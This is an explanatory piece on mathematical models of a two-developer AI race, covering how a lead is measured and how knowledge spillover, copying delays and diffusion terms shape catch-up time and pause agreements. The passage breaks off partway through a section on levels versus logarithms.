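# How models of a two-developer AI race represent knowledge passing from leader to follower

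## Two developers, three ways to measure a lead, and the race without spillover

Economists and forecasters use models of a two-developer AI race, which are small systems of equations, to study what happens to a lead in artificial intelligence. The developer with the more capable AI is the leader, and the other is the follower. Each has a capability level, A_L for the leader and A_F for the follower, and an equation of motion, which sets how fast that level rises. Some of what the leader learns reaches the follower, whose engineers read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its models' outputs or steal its code. This passage of knowledge is called a spillover, and a further term represents it by linking the two equations. Modellers write the spillover term in quite different ways, and their choice can determine whether a lead grows or shrinks.

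*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a very simple race. Two firms each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment, and a firm's capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds. Being more capable doesn't let a firm go faster, and no knowledge passes between the two. If both run at full speed, a leader ten units ahead stays ten units ahead.

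Automated research changes the rule for speed. Once AI systems do the research, a developer's progress depends on how good its own AI already is, and the equation of motion becomes

dA/dt = f(A)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which capability rises, and f is the function relating current capability to further progress. We call this dependence research feedback. It does not necessarily make progress explode. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that better AI does better research, but returns diminish because researchers make the easy discoveries first. The function f includes both effects.

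Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, classify the possible outcomes by an elasticity, the percentage by which progress rises when the level rises by one percent and outside inputs such as labour stay constant. If the elasticity is below one, the growth rate falls as the level grows. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential. If it is above one, the growth rate keeps rising, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They first apply the test to algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power that a given capability requires, but it works for any quantity that contributes to its own growth.

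A single number for capability hides some structure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits progress into the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform and the research output per unit of compute on those tasks, and shows that the slower of the two determines the pace. Two-developer models usually include all this in f and take the strength of the feedback as an input, so the question about the lead makes sense for any feedback strength.

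### Measuring the lead

The level gap is A_L − A_F, in the units of the capability scale. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) applies this measure to real companies by subtracting the developer's own score from the best rival's. The capability ratio is A_L divided by A_F, and its logarithm is the log gap. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of two economic blocs, uses differences of logarithms. The calendar lag, which forecasters also call the raw lead, is the time since the leader had the follower's current capability.

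The three measures of a lead can move in different directions in the same race. Suppose both developers improve at a rate of √A/3 per month, and the follower starts six months after the leader. This rate has an elasticity of one half with respect to A, so growth slows in percentage terms.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Level gap | Capability ratio | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4.00 | 6 months |
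| 24 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 1.78 | 6 months |
| 36 | 36 | 25 | 11 | 1.44 | 6 months |

Whether the leader is pulling away depends on how the lead is measured. The level gap nearly quadruples in two years, so by that measure the leader is pulling away. By the ratio, the follower is catching up, going from a quarter of the leader's capability to more than two thirds. Measured in time, the follower is as far behind as it was at the start.

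Part of the difficulty is that AI capability has no natural unit. If a modeller replaces capability with its logarithm, the log gap on the old scale becomes the level gap on the new one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, firms' profits rise exponentially with capability, so a constant level gap in capability means a constant ratio of profits. The calendar lag stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of levels, because it depends only on when the leader passed the follower's present level.

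The same lag in months can correspond to a small or large gap in capability, depending on when in the race it occurs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries and measures capability on an index from 0 to 1. A leader at full speed covers the second half of the index in the last three of eighteen months. On that path, a six-month lag is a gap of 0.06 on the index at the start and about 0.71 at the end.

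Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped now. It can differ a good deal from the calendar lag. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It attributed the difference to spillover, because much of China's progress comes from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and from algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halted leader supplies no new ones.

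### The same equation, some months apart

To see what spillover does, one needs the race without it. Let both developers obey dA/dt = f(A) with the same function f, and let the follower start from the same point τ months after the leader. No date appears in this equation. Progress depends on capability and on nothing else, so the follower passes through every level exactly as the leader did, only later:

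A_F(t) = A_L(t − τ)

The calendar lag stays at τ for every f, however strong the research feedback. Catch-up time also equals τ, because if the leader stopped, the follower would need as long to cover the remaining distance as the leader did.

The ratio behaves differently. Its logarithm changes at the difference between the two growth rates:

d/dt ln(A_L/A_F) = f(A_L)/A_L − f(A_F)/A_F

The leader is always at the higher level, so the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's depends on how the growth rate f(A)/A changes with A. If the rate falls as A rises, the ratio shrinks, as in the table. If growth is exponential at a rate of g per month, the ratio stays at e^(gτ), which is 1.82 for a rate of 10 percent and a lag of six months. If the rate rises with A, the ratio grows even though the lag stays the same.

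In an accelerating race, a constant lead in time becomes a growing ratio of capability. Suppose dA/dt = A²/60, an elasticity of two, and the leader has capability 1 in month 0 while the follower reaches that level in month 6. By month 30 the leader is at 2 and the follower at 1.67, a ratio of 1.2. The levels are 5 and 3.33 in month 48, 10 and 5 in month 54, and 20 and 6.67 in month 57, when the same six-month lead gives a ratio of 3. The formula goes to infinity at month 60, which no real developer will do, but the ratio grows well before then.

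Two people could agree on every fact about this race and still disagree about whether automated research entrenches the leader. One might point out that the follower still reaches every milestone six months late, while the other points to how much more the leader can now do in those six months. Which measure matters depends on the stakes. The ratio matters if the prize goes to whoever has far more capable systems than anyone else at some moment, and the lag matters if the crucial question is when a rival acquires a given dangerous capability.

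### Unequal compute and a moving calendar

The constant lag rests on two assumptions, and neither is safe.

The developers must have the same f. Suppose instead that the follower has less compute, so that at any given capability its research runs at 80 percent of the leader's speed. It then follows the leader's path more slowly and falls another fifth of a month behind every month, so a six-month lag grows to 8.4 months after a year. The gap in compute can be larger than the gap in speed. In Gan's calibration, progress rises with the square root of research compute, so a follower with 80 percent of the leader's speed has 64 percent of its compute.

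The equation must also not depend on the date, but in practice it does, because developers keep installing chips whether or not their models improve. When both developers have equal access to growing compute, the lag shrinks, because the leader gained its six months when a month of research produced less progress, and the follower can later cover the same ground faster. If that shared research capacity doubles every year, as Gan assumes, a calendar lag of six months falls to about 2.7 months after one year and 1.3 after two, even though no knowledge passes between the developers. Yet if the elasticity is above one, the capability ratio keeps widening while the lag shrinks.

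Gan calculates that, without diffusion, the follower must have half the leader's compute for the lag to hold at six months. This gives it 0.71 of the leader's present research capacity, which is what the leader had six months earlier. If the leader halts, that follower catches up in six months, while one with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months.

A modeller who sees a lag shrink therefore cannot put it down to spillover straight away. Growing inputs have the same effect.

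### The spillover term

Spillover enters as a second term in the follower's equation:

dA_F/dt = own research + spillover

Own research is the progress the follower would make if it learned nothing from the leader, and it may include research feedback. Spillover is the progress that the leader's knowledge adds, and it can easily be the larger part. In month 54 of the accelerating race, the follower is at capability 5 and the leader is at 10. The follower's own research adds about 0.42 a month. A spillover that closed a tenth of the gap each month would add another 0.5, more than doubling the follower's speed.

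Gan uses that rule, a constant share of the gap, but there are others. A modeller can instead let the follower have whatever the leader had a fixed number of months ago. The amount of knowledge that passes may also depend on the follower's absorptive capacity, its ability to use outside knowledge, which takes staff, compute and research of its own. Some progress may go into a common stock that both developers draw on, such as published findings and released models. Knowledge can also arrive all at once, when somebody steals a model's weights. The word "diffusion" suits gradual transfers, and "leakage" suits those the leader did not intend.

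### Countries and companies

Most published models of this kind describe countries or economic blocs. Gan's leader and follower are countries, Sytsma's are blocs, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year concerns the United States and China. The equations carry over easily to two companies, but the numbers may not. Gan chose the follower's parameters to match the AI Futures Project's judgments. With those parameters, the follower's own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would give, which would be an odd description of two leading companies that buy chips from the same suppliers.

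The channels through which knowledge passes also differ. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) lists several between research organisations: watching competitors, exchanging scientific information, reusing software, recruiting from a common labour market, and sometimes having access to the same models or tools. Most of these carry more knowledge between two companies in one city than between two rival states. They also run both ways, and Burtsev's equation has a transfer term for each direction, whereas Gan's has none from follower to leader.

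A company also sells its product, possibly to its rival. In a forum post, Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, imagined OpenAI training GPT-6, then using it to train GPT-7, and using GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without paying for the earlier steps. Commenters replied that the leader could keep its best models for internal use, or limit how much outsiders may run them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers labs that publish every capability finding at once. They all work from the same frontier, so no lab can get ahead.

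Fudenberg and Koh extend their two-firm race to the case where a firm's internal capability stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment. The lead that outsiders compute from released models can then be too large or too small, depending on which firm holds back more. A rival that learns only from released products also has to wait for the leader to deploy them.

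## A follower that copies after a fixed delay

Suppose the follower can obtain everything the leader knows, but only after waiting τ months. Its capability is then whatever the leader's was τ months ago:

A_F(t) = A_L(t − τ)

The copying delay τ is the time the follower's engineers take to hear of a discovery by the leader, reproduce it and train a model with it. Combining these steps into one number is crude, but it matches how people usually talk about the race, as when they say that one developer is six months behind another.

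At a steady growth rate of g per month, the capability ratio is again e^(gτ). If the leader's capability doubles every d months, the follower is τ/d doublings behind and the ratio is 2^(τ/d). With a six-month delay, the ratio is 1.41 if capability doubles every year, 4 if it doubles every three months, and 64 if it doubles every month. So if growth accelerates, the leader's relative advantage increases even though the copying delay stays the same.

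When the pace changes, the ratio takes τ months to adjust, because the log gap equals the growth that the leader has accumulated during the delay:

ln(A_L/A_F) = ∫ g(s) ds, from s = t − τ to s = t

Suppose the leader switches overnight from yearly to monthly doubling. Three months later, the six-month window contains three months of slow growth and three of fast growth, so the ratio has risen from 1.41 to 9.5. After six months it reaches 64 and stays there. During those six months the follower still doubles yearly, because it is copying work from before the switch. It then speeds up just as much as the leader did, so anyone who compared growth rates before then would wrongly think the leader was pulling away permanently.

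### What a constant lag can hide

A follower that is equal to the leader but started τ months later would follow exactly the same path without any spillover. The equation therefore cannot show whether any knowledge passes between the two developers, or how much.

Suppose the leader's capability A grows at dA/dt = f(A), and the follower's own research runs at a fraction κ of the leader's speed at the same capability. For the lag to stay constant, the follower's total speed must be f(A_F), where A_F is the follower's capability. Its own research supplies κf(A_F), so spillover has to supply the remaining (1 − κ)f(A_F). Spillover's share of the follower's progress therefore falls from all to none as κ rises from zero to one.

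A follower whose research runs at 80 percent of the leader's speed falls behind by a fifth of a month every month. If it starts six months behind and can copy anything the leader has had for nine months, its lag grows to nine months over the first fifteen months and then stops growing. During those fifteen months copying contributes nothing, because the follower has already discovered for itself everything old enough to copy. After that, copying supplies a fifth of its progress.

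Gan compares followers that have the same six-month lag and the same initial speed but get 81, 61, 41 or 0 percent of their initial progress from diffusion. Nobody could distinguish these followers by the initial lag and speeds alone. If the leader halted, however, they would need 12.0, 9.1, 7.6 and 6.0 months respectively to catch up.

A halt by the leader also distinguishes a pure copier from an equal independent follower, but only after τ months, when both have caught up. The copier then stops because it has nothing left to copy, while the independent follower moves past the leader. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need longer than its present lag to catch up with a halted United States. Neither kind of follower fits that estimate, which requires a spillover that weakens as the follower gets closer.

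### Months or research cycles

Why should the delay stay constant in months? If AI speeds up the leader's research, it may speed up the follower's copying too. A modeller can allow for this by counting the delay in research cycles, where a cycle is the work that raises the leader's capability by a set percentage. Take a doubling as the cycle and put the follower n cycles behind:

A_F = A_L/2^n, and τ = n × d

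When the follower is half a doubling behind, the leader-to-follower ratio is 1.41 however fast the leader doubles. The follower's lag is six months if the leader doubles yearly and about two weeks if it doubles monthly. If the lag were instead fixed at six months, speeding up from yearly to monthly doubling would multiply the ratio by 45.

Real copying probably mixes the two. Some steps take h months however good the AI is, and others speed up as much as the leader's research does, so τ = h + n × d. Each row below starts from a six-month delay and yearly doubling, which gives a ratio of 1.41.

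| Months that automation cannot shorten | Months that it can | Lag at monthly doubling | Ratio at monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 months | 64 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.25 months | 9.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.4 months | 2.7 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.5 months | 1.41 |

The steps that automation cannot shorten soon make up most of the delay. If they take only one month, the ratio is still almost twice what it would be under full automation.

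Better AI does little to speed up the movement of researchers between employers, because they have to negotiate, resign and settle in before their new colleagues learn much from them. Construction takes even longer. If a copied method needs a larger data centre than the follower has, the delay includes the time to build one. For a country under export controls, the delay may also include the time to build a chip industry.

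Automated research would speed up reading papers, testing a rival's released model and rewriting its methods in one's own code. *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* gives the example of connecting AI models through their internal representations instead of through text, which takes experts months but could take days with automation. A follower that knows the design should save time in the same way.

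Experiments fall somewhere in between because they need computing power as well as labour. In an essay on China's prospects, the AI Futures Project estimated that a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI worker as productive as the best human researchers, would speed up progress only 25 times because compute would limit it. Copying would face the same limit, but it may need fewer experiments than discovery did because the follower knows which idea worked and can skip many of the failures.

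Access to the leader's models can matter more than any of this. In Whitfill's example, a follower trains GPT-9 with the leader's GPT-8. It repeats none of the leader's intermediate cycles, so its delay is mostly the wait for GPT-8, which the leader partly controls. If the leader keeps each model internal for three months, and the follower needs six more to copy it after release, the full delay is nine months. The extra three months raise the ratio from 1.41 to 1.68 with yearly doubling and from 64 to 512 with monthly doubling, so a leader has much more reason to hold models back when progress is fast.

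### Who assumes a constant lag, and why it might not hold

The same essay by the AI Futures Project defends, mainly on the basis of compute, a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028, even as AI takes over AI research. The essay estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2024 and China had 15 percent, and it expects little change through 2027. American chips are spread across many companies, so the leading American project in the scenario has 15 to 20 percent of world compute, a modest lead over the 10 percent that China gathers into one national project. The essay argues that algorithms add little to this lead because developers constantly take each other's by hiring, reading publications and questioning released models.

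That lag may not depend on leaks at all. On Gan's assumptions, a follower with half the leader's compute settles at a six-month lag without any diffusion. A project with 10 percent of world compute would therefore settle six months behind one with 20 percent, and three and a half months behind one with 15 percent. Compute shares alone come close to reproducing the forecast range. This holds however strongly AI speeds up research, because both projects get the same help from AI when they reach the same capability.

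There is a respectable derivation of a constant lag for a follower that does its own research, but no comparable one for a follower that depends on copying. For a copying follower, it is an assumption that the lag stays constant in calendar time, and a graph of two steep curves drawn a fixed distance apart cannot support it. One reason to doubt it is that AI may also speed up theft. If AI-assisted attackers improve faster than defenders, a follower could steal code, weights and training data with less and less delay, and the lag would shrink as the leader advanced. If defenders improve faster, the lag could grow.

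In the AI Futures Project's scenario, both countries tighten security rapidly, but the group doubts that they could stop the leaks by 2027 or 2028. Isolating researchers on a military base without phones would make many of them quit and would slow research. In the group's later proposals for pacing American AI, the lead depends explicitly on security. The group wrote that American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so China could obtain superhuman AI right after those companies build it. Slowing down while improving security might even give the United States a larger lead at the superhuman level.

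The capability gap depends heavily on whether the delay stays fixed as research speeds up. If research runs 25 times faster and the lag stays at three to six months, the follower is behind by as much progress as used to take six to twelve and a half years. If the delay shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, the follower is four days to a week behind, and the capability gap is no larger than before. Measured lags of open-weight models come mostly from years when people did most of the research, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth.

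### When rivals see each other's progress late

A delay can also affect what a rival knows about the leader's capability, even when no research passes between them. Fudenberg and Koh study such an observation delay in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms try to keep to an agreed pace. A safety threshold X, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed v between zero and one. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen only while the more capable deployed system is above the threshold. When pacing, both firms develop at speed v, which keeps their deployed systems exactly on the threshold; racing means developing at speed one.

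An internal model becomes public, earns money and creates risk only after a fixed delay, D. Firm 1's profit at date t is therefore

exp(αA_1(t − D) − βA_2(t − D))

where α is the proportional gain from its own capability and β, which is smaller, is the loss from its rival's. The chance of disaster per unit of time is λ(A(t − D) − X(t)), where A is the higher of the two capabilities. Each firm knows its own progress up to the present, but its rival's only up to t − D.

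Now let one firm break the agreement and race. Its rival notices nothing for D units of time and keeps to speed v. By the time the rival sees the breach and starts racing as well, the cheater has a lead of

(1 − v)D

The lead is permanent because both firms now run at full speed. With a safety speed of one half, a one-year delay gives the cheater a lead equal to half a year of full-speed development, and a four-year delay gives it a lead of two years.

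Whether cheating pays depends on a comparison of discounted profits. Per unit of initial profit, and leaving out the profits that earlier development has already determined, keeping to the agreement for ever is worth

P = 1/(r − v(α − β))

where r is the discount rate. Breaking it is worth

B(D) = ∫₀^D e^(−(r − α + βv)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − v)D) ∫_D^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds

The integral from 0 to D covers the period in which the rival still paces, and the other integral covers the race that follows. The factor multiplying the second integral, e^(β(1 − v)D), is the lasting gain in profit from the hidden lead. Λ(s), the integral of λ((1 − v)u) from 0 to s, is the disaster risk accumulated since the cheater's faster development began to reach the market.

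For illustration, suppose α is 0.2, β 0.1 and r 0.3 per year, v is one half, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 7.5 percent a year. Pacing is then worth 4.00. Cheating is worth 3.80 with a one-year delay, so the agreement holds, but 4.12 with a four-year delay, so the agreement fails. Pacing and cheating are worth the same at a delay of about 32 months, the longest delay at which the agreement holds. If the hazard is only 6 percent a year, this limit falls to about ten and a half months, because firms with less to fear from a race have more reason to cheat.

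Fudenberg and Koh prove that such a limit exists only for intermediate risks. They summarise the risk in an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make an endless race from the threshold worth the same to the firms. If this hazard is below (1 − v)(α − β), which is 5 percent a year in the example, racing is worth more than pacing and no delay is short enough to sustain the agreement. If it is at least (1 − v)α, which is 10 percent in the example, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm prefers to stay on the threshold whatever it later learns about its rival. At any risk and any delay, both firms racing is also an equilibrium, so a short delay makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

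The delay can also be random. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and its rival learns of the stop after an exponentially distributed delay. If the delay averages six months, it has about a one in seven chance of lasting more than a year. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. When the average delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops. When it is short, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped.

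In the fixed-delay model, firms can make pacing easier to sustain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, work inside the companies. The evaluator could report how capable a hidden model is without revealing how the firm built it, which would shorten the observation delay without changing the copying delay.

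## Catch-up in proportion to the gap

Economists had both the fixed delay and an alternative to it sixty years ago. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why better-educated American farmers took up new techniques earlier. They began with a model in which everyday practice trails the best available technology by some number of years, and education shortens the delay. It did not satisfy them. People ought to adopt faster when the techniques they have not yet adopted are more profitable, and more schooling cannot shorten the delay overnight. So they wrote another model, in which practice A improves each year by a share Φ of its distance from the best available technology T:

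dA/dt = Φ(T − A)

Education raises Φ. If the frontier T grows at a rate λ, practice eventually grows at the same rate, and the gap between them settles at λ/Φ times the level of practice. For example, if the frontier grows at 2 percent a year and Φ is 10 percent, the frontier stays 20 percent ahead of practice. Faster frontier growth widens the gap, which closes only if the frontier stops growing.

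In that model, discoveries happen only at the frontier. In an AI race the follower also does research, so a model of the race adds a term for that research and keeps the rest. The follower then learns faster from the leader the further behind it is. The AI Futures Project's estimate for China requires a spillover of this kind.

### The follower's equation

Gan built the fullest version for AI, as part of a model of how long two rival powers could sustain an agreement to pause. With A_L and A_F for the two capability levels, the follower's equation is

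dA_F/dt = a₀ e^(γt) φ(A_F)/φ(0) + δ max(A_L − A_F, 0)

The expression before the plus sign represents the follower's own research. The constant a₀ is the speed of that research in month 0 for a follower at the bottom of the capability index, where AI has just automated machine learning engineering. The factor e^(γt) represents research capacity, which doubles every year. The function φ gives the research productivity of a model of a given capability. The research feedback is the ratio of φ for the follower's model to φ(0), the value at the bottom of the index. This ratio rises from 1 at the bottom to 10 at the top.

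The other term is diffusion. Each month the follower gains a share δ of the distance to the leader. The "max" sets that distance to zero once the follower is ahead, so knowledge never flows back.

In Gan's calibration, if the leader stops for 36 months, the follower passes it after 12 months and then has nobody to copy. The follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same capability and date, so the leader, restarting in month 36, still reaches the top of the index first, in month 39.6. A developer can therefore lose the lead in this model and still win the race, and a term for knowledge flowing back to the former leader would make that easier.

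### The resting gap and the catch-up time

The equation becomes solvable by hand if both developers' own research runs at a constant speed, a for the follower and ν for the leader. Write G for the level gap, A_L − A_F. The leader's progress widens it, and the follower's research and diffusion narrow it:

dG/dt = ν − a − δG

A wide gap produces a lot of diffusion and therefore shrinks. A narrow one produces little and therefore widens. The two tendencies balance when δG equals ν − a, which gives the resting gap

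G* = (ν − a)/δ

From any starting gap G₀, the distance to the resting gap shrinks at the rate δ:

G(t) = G* + (G₀ − G*)e^(−δt)

If the leader advances more slowly than the follower would through its own research alone, G* is negative. The gap then passes through zero as it moves toward G*, and the follower overtakes the leader.

Now let the leader halt, so that ν is zero. The gap heads for −a/δ, and the follower draws level when it crosses zero. At that moment the quantity G + a/δ has shrunk from G₀ + a/δ to a/δ, so the catch-up time T must satisfy

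e^(−δT) = (a/δ)/(G₀ + a/δ) = 1/(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

Taking logarithms gives

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

The number u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt, so diffusion supplies u/(1 + u) of the follower's progress at that point.

To compare this with the lag, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the halt. Both developers then moved at a + δG₀ a month, and the leader had covered the gap in G₀/(a + δG₀) months, which is the raw lead. Dividing one by the other leaves a formula in u alone:

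T/raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

The ratio is close to one when there is almost no diffusion, as it is for an equal follower doing its own research, and it rises without limit as u grows. Within this model, anyone who believes that a follower would take much longer to catch up than its present lag must therefore also believe that the follower depends heavily on the leader.

### A worked example

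Suppose the leader advances one unit a month and the follower keeps pace six units behind. The follower's own research supplies 0.20 units a month and diffusion supplies the other 0.80, so δ is 0.80/6, or about 0.133. The raw lead is six months, but if the leader halts, the follower catches up after twelve months.

| Months after the halt | Gap in units | Own research per month | Diffusion per month |
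|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The follower covers more than four of the six units in the first half of the year, while it still has plenty to learn from the leader. By month 9 its own research, which is slow, supplies two thirds of its progress. Diffusion still speeds up the follower, which would need almost 30 months to cover the six units without it. Catch-up takes longer than the lag because the follower had been relying on the leader's knowledge to keep up, and once the leader halts, the follower has a limited amount left to learn from it.

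How far the leader stays ahead depends on its speed. The table below assumes the leader has held each speed long enough for the gap to settle, with a and δ unchanged.

| Leader's speed, units per month | Resting gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2 | 13.5 | 6.8 months | 17.2 months |
| 4 | 28.6 | 7.1 months | 22.4 months |

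Doubling the speed from one to two more than doubles the gap but adds less than a month to the lag. Dividing the resting gap by ν shows why:

lag = (1 − a/ν)/δ

The lag cannot exceed 1/δ, which is 7.5 months here, however fast the leader moves, but catch-up time has no upper limit. At the resting gap, catch-up time equals ln(ν/a)/δ, so each doubling of the leader's speed adds 5.2 months to the time it could stop for safety work before the follower caught up. A forecaster who watched only the lag would wrongly conclude that the leader gains almost nothing by accelerating.

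The lag is also misleading just after the leader's speed changes. Suppose the leader suddenly doubles its speed. The gap starts to widen, diffusion increases at once, and the follower accelerates while it is still catching up on progress the leader made at the old speed. The lag therefore falls from 6 months to about 4.8 over the first five months. It then rises as the follower reaches the progress the leader made at double speed. One year after the change, the lag passes 6 months, and it then approaches 6.8. With a fixed copying delay, it would have stayed at 6 months throughout.

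These results assume that δ stays the same when research speeds up, which is the delay model's assumption about calendar time in a different form. If AI doubles the leader's speed, the follower's own speed and the diffusion rate, the gap stays at six units and both the lag and the catch-up time halve. If AI doubles only the two research speeds, the gap settles at twelve units and the lag stays at six months.

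A leader that slows down can stay ahead but have less time to pause before the follower catches up. At half speed, the follower never overtakes it, but if the leader then stopped, the follower would catch up in under seven months. If the leader slows to a tenth of a unit a month, half the speed of the follower's own research, it falls behind after about 16 months.

Gan's full model has the same threshold, expressed as a share of compute. To stay ahead indefinitely, the leader must keep about 0.86 percent of its compute in capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. With 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The minimum is this low only because Gan's follower does so little research. A leader just above the minimum also has almost no time to react. Even with 2.5 percent in research, the catch-up time falls as low as 2.9 months.

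### Where the numbers come from

Gan puts the AI Futures Project's figures for the United States and China into the formula for the ratio, with a catch-up time of twelve months:

| Raw lead | Catch-up time divided by raw lead | u | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94 percent |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80 percent |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58 percent |

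Gan fits the full model separately because research speeds up during the catch-up. The values of a₀ and δ are chosen so that the follower starts six months behind, moves as fast as the leader did six months earlier, and would need twelve months to catch a halted leader. This gives a δ of 10.6 percent a month and an initial diffusion share of 81 percent. The follower keeps pace in the sense that it retraces the leader's path at the leader's old speed. But its initial speed is about 62 percent of the leader's current speed, so the level gap is widening.

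Gan also refitted the model with a slower race, in which the leader takes 36 months to cross the index instead of 18. The diffusion rate came out at 11.2 percent and the share at 82 percent. These two numbers depend almost entirely on the lag and the catch-up time, so the length of the race hardly affects them.

Both figures are judgments that the AI Futures Project offered in a post of tentative proposals, written in most of a week, with no measurement reported behind either. Gan openly describes the diffusion share as implied by the model, not observed. The reasoning is also circular. The forecasters thought catch-up would take a year because they believed that much of China's progress came from American models and algorithms. The calibration converts that year back into a diffusion share of about 80 percent, which adds no evidence for their belief. Had they said nine months instead of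 twelve, with the same six-month lag, the share would have been 58 percent.

Compute figures give some reason to doubt the calibration. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage over China at nine to one. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a follower with a ninth of the compute would work at a third of the leader's speed. The calibrated follower works at only 13 percent of the leader's speed, which implies a compute advantage of nearly sixty to one. Gan's alternative followers, which catch up in 9.1 and 7.6 months, work at 27 and 42 percent of the leader's speed. If China used its chips as well as the United States does, it would fall between these two, and a pause would give the leader eight or nine months rather than a year. The year could still be right if China uses its compute much less effectively,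 or if the square-root rule is wrong.

It is also unclear which kinds of help belong in the diffusion term. A forum post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes gains from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. They argue, rightly, that what matters for a slowdown is how the gap would develop during it, and that today's lag does not determine this.

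But some items on their list don't become less useful as the gap closes. A smuggled chip works just as well after the leader halts, so in Gan's equation it belongs in the term for the follower's own research. Distillation fits the diffusion term much better, since the student gains little from a model barely stronger than itself. Counting everything China gets from the United States as diffusion will make the model overstate how much a halt slows China.

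### Cutting diffusion or cutting the follower's research

A government that wants more time can try to reduce either term. Better security at the leading companies reduces diffusion, and export controls on chips slow the follower's own research. Gan runs the full model with each change in place from the start. In the model, AI development also carries a risk of catastrophe, and the leader lowers that risk by doing safety research while it pauses.

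| Change | Catch-up time | Catastrophe risk with a 12-month pause | Risk with the longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29 percent | 29 percent |
| Growth of follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 28 percent | 24 percent |
| Follower's own research speed cut by a quarter | 13.5 months | 28 percent | 24 percent |
| Diffusion rate halved | 14.9 months | 25 percent | 18 percent |

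Halving diffusion does much better in the table, but it is compared with a cut of only a quarter in the other term. In the constant-speed example, equal cuts have almost equal effects. Cutting either term by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 to 13.8 months, and halving either one raises it to a little over 16. So the table does not show that security is the better instrument. That also depends on what each cut would cost, which Gan leaves out.

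The near-tie is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. Gan proves that, for small changes, a 1 percent cut in the follower's own research adds 1 percent of the raw lead to the catch-up time, while a 1 percent cut in diffusion adds 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up, the two amounts are equal, so a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If catch-up still takes twelve months, cutting diffusion adds twice as much time as cutting research when the lead is four months, and half as much when it is eight. The AI Futures Project's range for the lead is four to eight months, so we cannot tell from it which cut delays catch-up more.

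These figures hold the gap at its starting value, as if the cut and the halt came in the same month. If security improves years earlier, the gap has time to widen. If δ is halved in the worked example and the race continues at full speed, the gap settles at 12 units instead of 6. A leader that then halted would have 24 months before the follower caught up, compared with about 17 if the follower's own research had been halved equally early. A leader that expects to stop one day therefore gains far more from improving security early than from doing so at the last moment. However, the gap widens slowly, taking over ten months to move halfway to its new level with the lower δ.

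Compute growth counteracts all of this. If both sides stop and the follower later resumes at full speed, Gan finds that the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it resumes immediately, 8.6 after a one-year pause, and 5.7 after a two-year pause. The capability gap is the same in each case, but chips keep arriving during the pause, so the follower's own research runs twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Diffusion does not speed up, because it depends only on the gap, so a follower that relies on it gains less from waiting than one that does not. A two-year pause cuts its catch-up time to 48 percent of the original, compared with 28 percent for a follower with no diffusion.

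### Levels or logarithms

So far the gap has been a number of units on a poorly defined scale. If both developers' capabilities grow exponentially, the modeller has to decide whether diffusion closes a share of the difference in capability or a share of the difference in its logarithm. This choice affects what happens to the lag when the leader accelerates.

Let the leader's capability grow at a rate g, and let a now stand for the growth rate that the follower's own research would produce. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, add own growth to the Nelson–Phelps model in this way and keep the gap in levels:

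dA_F/dt = aA_F + δ(A_L − A_F)

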